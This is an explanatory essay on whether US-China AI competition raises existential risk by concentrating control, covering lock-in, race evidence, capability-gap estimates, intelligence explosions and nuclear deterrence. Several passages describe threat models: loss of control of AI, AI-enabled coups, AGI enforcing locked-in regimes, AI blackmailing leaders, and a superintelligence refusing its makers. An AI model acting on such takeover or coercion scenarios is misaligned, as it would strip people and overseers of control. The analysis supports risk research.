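# Does US-China competition in AI raise existential risk by concentrating control of the technology?

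## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and many politicians and defence planners in both countries regard it as a source of economic and military power. Private companies build most of the systems, while the two governments fund and regulate the work. Since 2022 Washington has also restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to obtain AI with general, human-level abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as one sign that Americans have come to see the competition as a race.

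One fear about US-China competition in AI is that whoever first builds machines far more capable than people could gain permanent control over everyone else. Some writers rank that outcome beside human extinction, a more extreme concern than the trade and conventional weapons issues that take up much of the debate. These writers disagree on what to do about it. Some hold that the United States must stay ahead of China to prevent it, while others hold that trying to stay ahead makes it, or something worse, more likely.

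### Extinction, collapse and lasting tyranny

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, defined it as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Alignment Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Existential risk* reproduces this definition and gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction.

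In *The precipice* (2020), another philosopher, Toby Ord, sorts these catastrophes by the kind of world they make permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves one without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value. A lasting tyranny would be an example. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions. She grants that a definition based on extinction alone is useful to work with, but finds that it leaves out cases of interest.

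On these definitions, a tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if it is both permanent and wide in reach. A cruel regime that falls after fifty years is a catastrophe but not an existential one, because people can rebuild afterwards. Permanence is also much of the reason these risks matter morally. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, notes that many theories of value give enormous expected value to even small reductions in such risks, since the whole future is at stake. A permanent dictatorship in one country, with free and secure countries around it, would be dreadful for its subjects but would not qualify, because much of humanity's future would still be open.

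Concentrated control is relevant because of this third form of catastrophe. A lasting tyranny requires rulers whom neither their own people nor foreign powers can remove, whereas extinction could follow from a war or a pathogen that nobody controls. In this dispute, concentrated control means that one government, company or small group commands advanced AI and others cannot effectively check it.

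### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, describes very advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

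It is uncertain when such systems might arrive. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put an even chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that estimates have since moved earlier, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few maintaining that it already exists. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems help design better AI systems, which then do the same, a feedback process known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

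A lead is the time by which one side's best AI systems are ahead of the other's. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one side to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. Most leads in technology are not decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions that superintelligence would have to meet to provide a decisive advantage. It would have to increase military capability very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that now protects a weaker nuclear state from a stronger one. The paper assumes, without trying to prove it, that superintelligence can do both, in order to examine what would follow.

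Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that nobody inside or outside it can undo any longer. No past ruler could be confident of achieving this, if only because rulers die and their successors change course. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how AGI might change that. The founders of a regime would write a constitution and give an AGI the power to enforce it. They would store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) in several places, so that losing one copy does no harm, and periodically reload the original to check that later systems still keep to its aims. It would be as if Americans could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on disputes about the US Constitution, and had to obey them. The same method could lock in a constitution that protects liberty, so the claim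 that a regime would be locked in and the claim that it would be tyrannical need separate support.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in a way that humans can no longer correct. This differs from the worry about concentrated control, which is that too few people command AI, because after a loss of control nobody commands it. AI systems could cause harm this way without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill because it lies where the reservoir of a hydroelectric project must go. It is unclear how likely loss of control is. A 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which they also quote, concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that AI systems seeking power pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

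### The chain of links

The claim that US-China competition raises existential risk by concentrating control can now be written out as a chain:

1. The United States and China are racing, in the sense that each speeds up because it fears that the other will reach AGI or superintelligence first.
2. A lead in that race can become control over everyone else.
3. That control can last.
4. Whoever holds it would use it badly.
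5. The race makes this outcome, a war or a loss of control more likely than the alternative to racing would.

A reader can accept some of these and reject others. Many writers, including Rendall and colleagues, doubt that China is racing at all. Even if they are right, that would not settle the matter, because fear of a rival can drive a build-up whether or not the rival is ahead. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* (2023) describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American policymakers believed that the Soviet Union was outpacing them in nuclear-capable missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, but the mistaken belief still contributed to a destabilising expansion of its missile forces.

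Whether a lead in AI becomes control depends on the technology and on what rivals do in the meantime, such as stealing the leader's designs or catching up on their own. Control also might not last, since a state could win a confrontation and lose control a generation later. Whether the holder would use control badly depends on who it is and what restrains it. A permanent order under a tolerant government might be objectionable in principle but still leave people most of what they value.

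Even if a lead can become control, that control can last, and the likely holder is dangerous, competition with China is not necessarily to blame, because a company without any foreign rival could in principle take the same path. Competition is at fault only if it makes that path more likely. A race could also raise existential risk without anyone gaining lasting control, because the prospect of such control could itself lead to dangerous decisions. A government that believes, even wrongly, that its rival is close to a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues make this point about fears of a disarming first strike, which could make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified. A developer who believes a rival is close to a decisive advantage might skip safety tests.

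### Who would hold the control

Much of the American debate focuses on control by the Chinese state. The fear is that AI would give the Chinese Communist Party, which already governs without elections or independent courts, the means to make its rule permanent at home and extend it abroad.

The second candidate is the US government, or a part of it. A system that gave the United States a decisive advantage over other countries would give the people in charge of it a similar advantage over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman say that group could be very small: one company, the leader of a project, or part of the national security establishment. They think a successful coup would become far more likely. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI in place of the people it would otherwise need. This could remove one of the older safeguards against coups, the ability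 of soldiers and officials to refuse to obey.

The third candidate is an American company. No company today has coercive power close to that of a great state, so it would have to get that power from its AI systems or from a government that had come to depend on them. The candidates are not fully separate, since a state could take over a company's systems at the last moment, and a company could act in a state's name while making the important decisions itself.

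Someone who worries about one holder of powerful AI can also worry about the others. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei listed repression by autocratic states among the main dangers of powerful AI, but he also warned democracies about their own use of it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

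### One premise, two conclusions

Both camps in the dispute think that the first to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage. One camp concludes from this that "our side" must be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly for the sake of safety. He reasoned that with a healthy lead, it could use some of its extra time for more safety work at the critical stage, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei's essay also calls for speed, though with more visible unease. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises the essay as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

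The other camp starts from the same premise but concludes that nobody should race. If superintelligence is as powerful as the first camp believes, a rival has reason to stop the project by force, and the system's power would make any mistake in controlling it more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race therefore make it self-defeating. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing: the United States might be overtaken, the contest might trigger a war, and humans might lose control of AI altogether.

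Much of American policy fits neither camp. Katzke and Futerman observed in 2024 that the dominant view in US politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China. They think it can do this without joining a race to superintelligence.

The camps disagree partly about what China would do if the United States held back. They also disagree about how bad a lasting tyranny would be compared with extinction. Someone who considers the two equally bad will accept some risk of extinction to avoid tyranny. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind.

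### More likely than what?

The claim that a race "raises" risk depends on a comparison with some baseline, which authors often leave unstated. At least three baselines are possible.

- **One side far ahead.** The leader has time for caution and little reason to panic. It also has the best chance of gaining control that nobody can check.
- **A close contest.** A decisive advantage is harder to obtain, but both sides have the strongest motive to cut corners, and each may fear that the other is about to pull away.
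- **Mutual restraint.** Both sides slow down or stop short of superintelligence, which relieves the pressure as long as neither cheats. If they pool their work in a single international project, as some propose, that project becomes a concentration of power in its own right.

An argument that a race is worse than mutual restraint therefore doesn't show that a race is worse than a wide American lead. Likewise, evidence that a wide lead is safer than a close contest isn't evidence against an agreement.

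Katzke and Futerman give a numerical example in which the answer depends on the choice of baseline. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the system and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that threatens human survival. It believes that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, leading to either a loss of control or a decisive advantage for China. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares above all about its own survival compares 10% with 20% and builds the system.

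The figures are invented, and different assumptions can easily reverse the verdict. The example counts an American superintelligence under human control as a safe outcome. If there were a 15% chance that its controllers would use it to establish a lasting tyranny, the total risk of going ahead would be 10% plus 15% of the remaining 90%, or 23.5%, and abstaining would be safer. Someone who thinks a Chinese advantage would be bad but reversible should give the 20% less weight, which also favors abstaining. The example assumes that the United States abstains alone. If an agreement with working checks cut the chance that China goes ahead from 20% to 5%, abstaining would carry half the risk of building the system, even on the original figures.

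## Are the United States and China racing, and how far apart are they?

The argument's first premise is that the two countries are racing, each out of fear of the other. American politicians often treat this as settled. But people use "race" for at least three contests, and a country can compete hard in one while showing little interest in another.

### Three contests under one word

The United States and China compete most visibly for market share and for global adoption of their models, chips and standards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI "czar", has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of race to securing oil rather than to building nuclear weapons.

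Chinese companies can win customers without having the best models. Most of them publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and adapt the models, and they charge far less than foreign rivals. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counts over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash, Coinbase and the San Francisco start-up Polsia have adopted Chinese models. Polsia cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Its founder says he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem.

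The second contest is over military uses of AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while defence contractors warned Congress about China. This contest does not require AGI, because armies can use much weaker systems for surveillance or targeting. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are all civilian, with little or no connection to its armed forces. But an army can use a company's model without any such connection if it can download the weights.

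The third contest is to build AGI or superintelligence. Fears of lasting control depend on this one, because it is the only one of the three in which arriving first might decide the outcome permanently. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether there is a finish line, and notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. These strengths would help China spread AI through its economy, but they are not evidence that it is about to build the most capable system.

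### The American side

In 2024, the Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and the proposal was explicitly about the third contest. Neither administration has set one up.

The Biden administration came closest to racing in the strict sense. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among administration officials after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Reporters from the news site Axios later wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

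President Trump's administration uses the language of a race more freely, but its goal in that race is less clear. Its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Most of the plan concerns the contests for adoption and military use: fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, exports of American technology, and more purchases by the Department of Defense. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". In September 2026, while playing down calls for a slowdown, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, also note that his government has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which a government determined to reach AGI first would have reason to refuse.

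American companies' spending fits the idea of a race to AGI much better. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. It is difficult to say how much of this is due to China, because each company also fears the others and would still fear them if Chinese AI disappeared.

### What Beijing wants

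China has publicly aimed to lead in AI since 2017, when a government plan set the goal of becoming the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). But leadership in AI can mean many things, and the policies that followed are mostly about using AI.

The most comprehensive of these is the AI Plus initiative of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through Chinese industry, raise growth and ease the strain of demographic change. Gong Ke, a Chinese academic, said at Davos that the document does not mention AGI, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. He said the omission reflected the government's greater emphasis on adoption, not a failure to understand AGI's importance. His remarks are evidence about Beijing's priorities, but people who cite the omission as proof that Beijing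 has no interest in AGI are going further than he did.

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the promise came with no date, budget or preferred method. A month later Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology rather than to reach AGI (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). China's top economic planning body has likewise compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

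Some heads of Chinese laboratories speak openly of AGI, including Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba. Wu has also spoken of superintelligence, but their government has not obviously followed them. After Liang met Premier Li Qiang to discuss the government's work report for 2025, the published report referred to AI Plus and to AI-enabled phones and computers. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* joked that AI Plus means AI plus "literally anything but AGI".

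Chinese laboratories also have less money. Zhipu, one of the leading ones, has raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and its stock market flotation, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. State funding is substantial but spread out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment. Bank financing for an industry is quite different from a government project that brings together the country's best scientists and chips, and *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, found no sign of such a project.

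Other analysts think China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes frontier breakthroughs and diffusion through the economy as inseparable parts of one policy. On this view, the documents about factories and hospitals are compatible with a drive for AGI, because widespread use brings in money and political support. The foundation dates the institutional effort to 2020, when Beijing and several provinces began to include AGI in local initiatives, and holds that AI Plus made AGI-linked targets national.

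Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. If Gong is right that AI Plus never mentions AGI, the claim that its targets are linked to AGI rests on interpretation. The local initiatives are ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A city that promotes it may want machines that outperform human experts, or just AI that is useful in many kinds of work.

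One weakness of the argument that China is not pursuing AGI is that it often treats the American route, training ever larger language models on ever more chips, as the only one. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI must have a body and learn from the physical world. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, this approach also appears in China's 15th Five-Year Plan. A government that took it seriously would spend on robotics and self-driving cars, and to an American observer it would seem to have chosen to spread existing AI through the economy rather than pursue AGI.

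The think tank CNAS interpreted China's behaviour in four ways and concluded that the truth is a messy mixture of all of them. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This seems the best summary of the current evidence. It also suggests that any claim about Chinese aims needs a date, since Beijing's priorities are changing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, for example, wrote in September 2025, before the Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI.

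### A race that Americans invented?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China is not racing. He makes this argument in "The most dangerous fiction", a book chapter that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes at length. He adds that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West, and that many of the people who tell it stand to gain from it. He says the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

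He developed the argument with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in "When the chips are down" (April 2026), and one of his co-authors presented much of the evidence in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would let China take the lead. In its comments on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times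 and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar statements by Anthropic, Google and members of Congress.

This record shows that fear of China has been useful to companies, some of which have used it to argue for incompatible policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales so that China falls further behind. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. But a motive to exaggerate a threat doesn't prove the threat false, and not everyone who promoted this one was seeking profit. Two think tanks that shaped Biden's policy, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. People there could have been mistaken about China, but they had no contracts to win by warning about it.

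The most important reply is that a state may race without saying so. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a government that believed AGI would bring dominance would have good reason to hide its interest. Public documents are therefore weak evidence, and activities that are hard to conceal are a better guide. A state-led project on the American model would need to gather computing power in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese laboratories also still give away most of their best models, which would be odd if China were racing in secret.

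China could still change course later. It is short of advanced chips, so its lack of a central project could be due more to limited capacity than to lack of interest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. This advice is consistent with the government starting to treat its researchers' knowledge as secret, but it would also make sense in a contest for markets or weapons. Beijing could also let private laboratories do the work and take control of the results later, in which case there would be no state project to find.

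The race narrative can also help create the race it describes. The 2025 Action Plan came out just before an AI conference in Shanghai, where one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues likewise fear that China will feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks two barely controlled races are already under way, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

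The evidence for the first link is stronger on the American side than on the Chinese side. Fear of Chinese AGI shaped Biden's policy, and a broader fear of losing to China shapes Trump's. Chinese laboratories are trying to catch up with American ones, but there is little evidence that fear of American AGI determines how fast Beijing moves.

### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually measure the lead in months. They check how long ago an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests. Across dozens of tests, the American lead was about six and a half months in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

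Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the gap at six to seven months, based on Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that figure in November, along with an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Asia Society's estimate is lower, at two to three months.

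Estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models range from about 3% to 28%. On one index that Ahmed cites, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47, or 28% less. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, reported a gap of around 3% in October, the lowest on record. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

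These numbers need not contradict each other, because they depend on the tests. Suppose the best American model scores 96 out of 100 on an easy test and the best Chinese model scores 93. The gap is about 3%, and if American models first reached 93 seven months ago, it is also seven months. The leading models score close together near the top of easy tests and further apart on harder ones. The index that Ahmed cites has also changed its method, so its current scores cannot be compared directly with older ones.

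A small experiment by Bloomberg Businessweek, which El Financiero published in Spanish, illustrates the difference between the contests. Seven Chinese and American models had to build a website for a fictional coffee shop from the same instructions. Most scored 100% on functional accuracy, so the test could not show which was the most capable, but their costs differed. Anthropic's Fable 5 used $48.99 of computation, compared with $11.91 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. For a business that needs a website, China has caught up, but the result has almost no bearing on which country is closer to AGI.

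A lag measured in months covers only models that outsiders can test, so it misses anything a laboratory keeps to itself. Epoch's Chinese reference point, GLM 5.3, has published weights, and a better Chinese model that stayed closed would not show up in this comparison. The gap in ability that a given lag represents also depends on how fast AI improves. If AI abilities doubled every year, a country six months behind would have about 70% of the leader's ability, but if they doubled every four months, it would have about 35%.

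Perhaps the largest complication is that China's progress depends partly on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The measured gap is therefore a poor guide to how fast China would advance if it had no leader to follow. 80,000 Hours estimates that China also has roughly a sixteenth of America's computing power.

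Better measurement of the gap might not calm anyone. Sacks took a lead of "six to nine months" as a reason to hurry, since every month counted. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she reports that nobody had a clear answer. Throughout the previous year, evaluations had shown Chinese models behind while people said that China was catching up. She thinks these people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful capabilities. If she is right, a wider lead would do little to remove the fear that drives the American side of the race.

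## How could a lead in AI become lasting control?

In most industries, a lead of a few months means little because rivals catch up. People who fear lasting control think AI could be different because AI systems can help build their successors. They argue that a head start in research could lead to military superiority, and then to a government that nobody can remove.

### How a short lead could grow

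If one side's AI systems became good enough to do most AI research and its progress sped up tenfold, it would make a decade of progress at the human pace each year, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the experts gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

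If the leader is four months ahead when its pace jumps tenfold, it will make 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace in the four months the follower takes to reach the same point. That is roughly the gap between ChatGPT in November 2022 and the models of March 2026. Most estimates put today's lead at six to seven months, which would grow to a gap of more than five years.

The result depends on the difference between the two sides' speeds. Starting from a four-month lead, the gap after four months is 4 + 4 × (leader's pace − follower's pace), where both paces are multiples of the old one:

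| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap after four months, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 5 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |

A follower that speeds up early keeps the gap small, whether it uses its own research systems or the leader's, if those are for sale. If it speeds up late, the gap stops growing, but the follower stays 40 months behind until the leader slows down.

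Some models assume that progress accelerates rather than staying at a constant tenfold pace. Ord describes a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and computer speed in the model reaches infinity by the end of the fourth year. At that point, a follower four months behind on the same path would have completed only three doublings and would have lost the contest.

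Ord does not expect real growth of this kind. The generation time is his term for how long each trip around the feedback loop takes. He shows that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks to zero fast enough. Some loops, such as improving the software around a model, take seconds. Training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips could take decades. If no doubling in Solomonoff's model could take less than three months, the follower would never be more than two doublings behind, though that is still a large gap.

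Limits on AI progress would also help the follower. AI may run out of useful training data or reach the limits of its type of hardware well before it reaches the limits of intelligence. The leader would then stall, and a follower four months behind would reach the same point four months later, unless the leader had used that time to stop it. Ord still thinks that AI self-improvement would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

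### Is the feedback under way?

Models of this feedback often start from the equation Ȧ = kA^r, where A measures how good the AI is, Ȧ is how fast A rises, and k is a constant. When r is below 1, percentage growth slows as the AI improves. When r is above 1, percentage growth speeds up, even without more people or chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. In the paper, r combines two effects. One is the direct effect of old discoveries on new ones, which is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors because ideas get harder to find. The other is a loop in which better algorithms make more capable systems, which then find better algorithms.

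The loop's strength is the product of its two effects. In an invented example, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, so the loop contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct effect is also 0.4, r is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and the acceleration dies out. If AI took over more of the research and the 0.5 rose to 0.9, r would be 1.12 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

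Their estimate from actual data, published in September 2026, falls below the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. To reach the threshold, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9%, judging by speed-ups engineers report. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the figure has been rising. Ord is warier of all such measurements, because small errors near the threshold can change the answer and returns over a limited period cannot show whether an explosion is under way.

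A lead can grow without self-sustaining acceleration, so the 15% threshold matters less for this dispute than it might seem. In the table above, the lead grows as long as one side works faster. Chinese laboratories also have coding agents, so today's feedback widens the American lead only to the extent that American agents are better or more numerous.

Both sides also have to wait for experiments. A ten-week research cycle might include six weeks of thinking and programming and four weeks of running tests on a cluster of chips. If AI did the six weeks' work ten times faster, the cycle would still take 4.6 weeks, so research would go only 2.2 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of compute, data and human judgement as possible bottlenecks. A compute bottleneck would slow the leader down, but it would slow China down more as long as China has far fewer chips.

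AI could become much better at a narrow task, such as making AI training more efficient, without improving as fast at other work. A forty-month lead in training methods might then mean a far smaller lead in finding submarines.

### Would it overcome nuclear deterrence?

Finding submarines matters because of nuclear deterrence. A country that can still destroy a few of its attacker's cities is very hard to coerce, even if it is far behind in everything else. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines three ways AI might take that ability away. AI could locate and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or improve missile defences enough to stop any missiles that survive an attack.

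Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the boldest claim. He thinks superintelligent systems could find the weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary by LawAI, an institute that studies AI and the law, spells out the consequences: the first country to do this would soon be the only nuclear power, and could demand tribute or annex territory. The commentary's own authors are unsure whether he is right. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* repeats another writer's comparison, in which a country alone with superintelligence is like the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. (The conquistadors also had smallpox and many thousands of local allies.)

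The political scientist James Fearon wrote the most detailed reply, a chapter in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He uses the example of North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. But its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and it has kept them despite America's vast superiority. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid a stronger one.

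An attacker who wanted to avoid nuclear retaliation would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same time. If there are 100 hidden weapons and each attempt to destroy one independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 37%. At 99.9% it rises to about 90%, which still leaves roughly a one in ten chance of losing a city. The attacker could not know which figure was right, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the odds reliably without real-world tests, and notes that the defender can use decoys to make the attack harder.

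He also suggests ways to counter the other methods. If sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Missile defences would have to stop hypersonic missiles that change course at random, and even if a defence were perfect, a country could smuggle small bombs past it, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. A country can protect its weapons from cyberattack by cutting them off from outside networks and giving its crews codes on paper. A successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy them or overthrow the government.

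It would be hard to design a better case against the single overwhelming strike.

 

The case is weaker on timing. Moving submarines or hiding bombs takes months or years, and Fearon accepts that it would help if the defender had time to adjust. A leader whose research had jumped 40 months ahead might leave its rivals less time than he assumes. But the leader would also need time to manufacture billions of drones and train forces to use them, and faster research does not by itself speed up factories. A rival that saw the drones being built could disperse its weapons or attack first.

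Fearon's argument also doesn't rule out partial control. Nuclear deterrence protects countries with nuclear weapons and perhaps their allies, but most states have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally with them. A leader in AI could dominate many of these states without defeating anyone's deterrent. Fearon also doesn't claim to have an answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he finds the idea fanciful. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney mentions another obstacle to control, that a superintelligence might refuse to help its own country disempower others. That would depend on how its makers had trained it, and a government set on domination would presumably train it to obey.

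On present evidence, a lead in AI is more likely to increase a country's influence than to give it a decisive advantage over another nuclear power. Even a small chance of such an advantage matters because the stakes are high, but the evidence is too weak to justify planning as if being first would probably produce one.

### How leads leak

A lead can become lasting control in these ways only if the leader keeps it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. The atomic bomb is a precedent. Soviet spies copied the American plutonium design, and the Soviet Union tested its own version in 1949, four years after the first American test.

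A follower that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The stolen copy soon falls behind if the leader is moving fast. If the leader is working at ten times the old pace, a model stolen a month ago is behind by what used to be ten months of progress. But if the stolen model can do AI research, the follower can use it to speed up too. In the table, the follower's pace would rise from 1 towards 10, and the gap would stop growing if it reached 10. How far the pace rises depends on how many copies of the model the follower can run, and therefore on how many chips it has.

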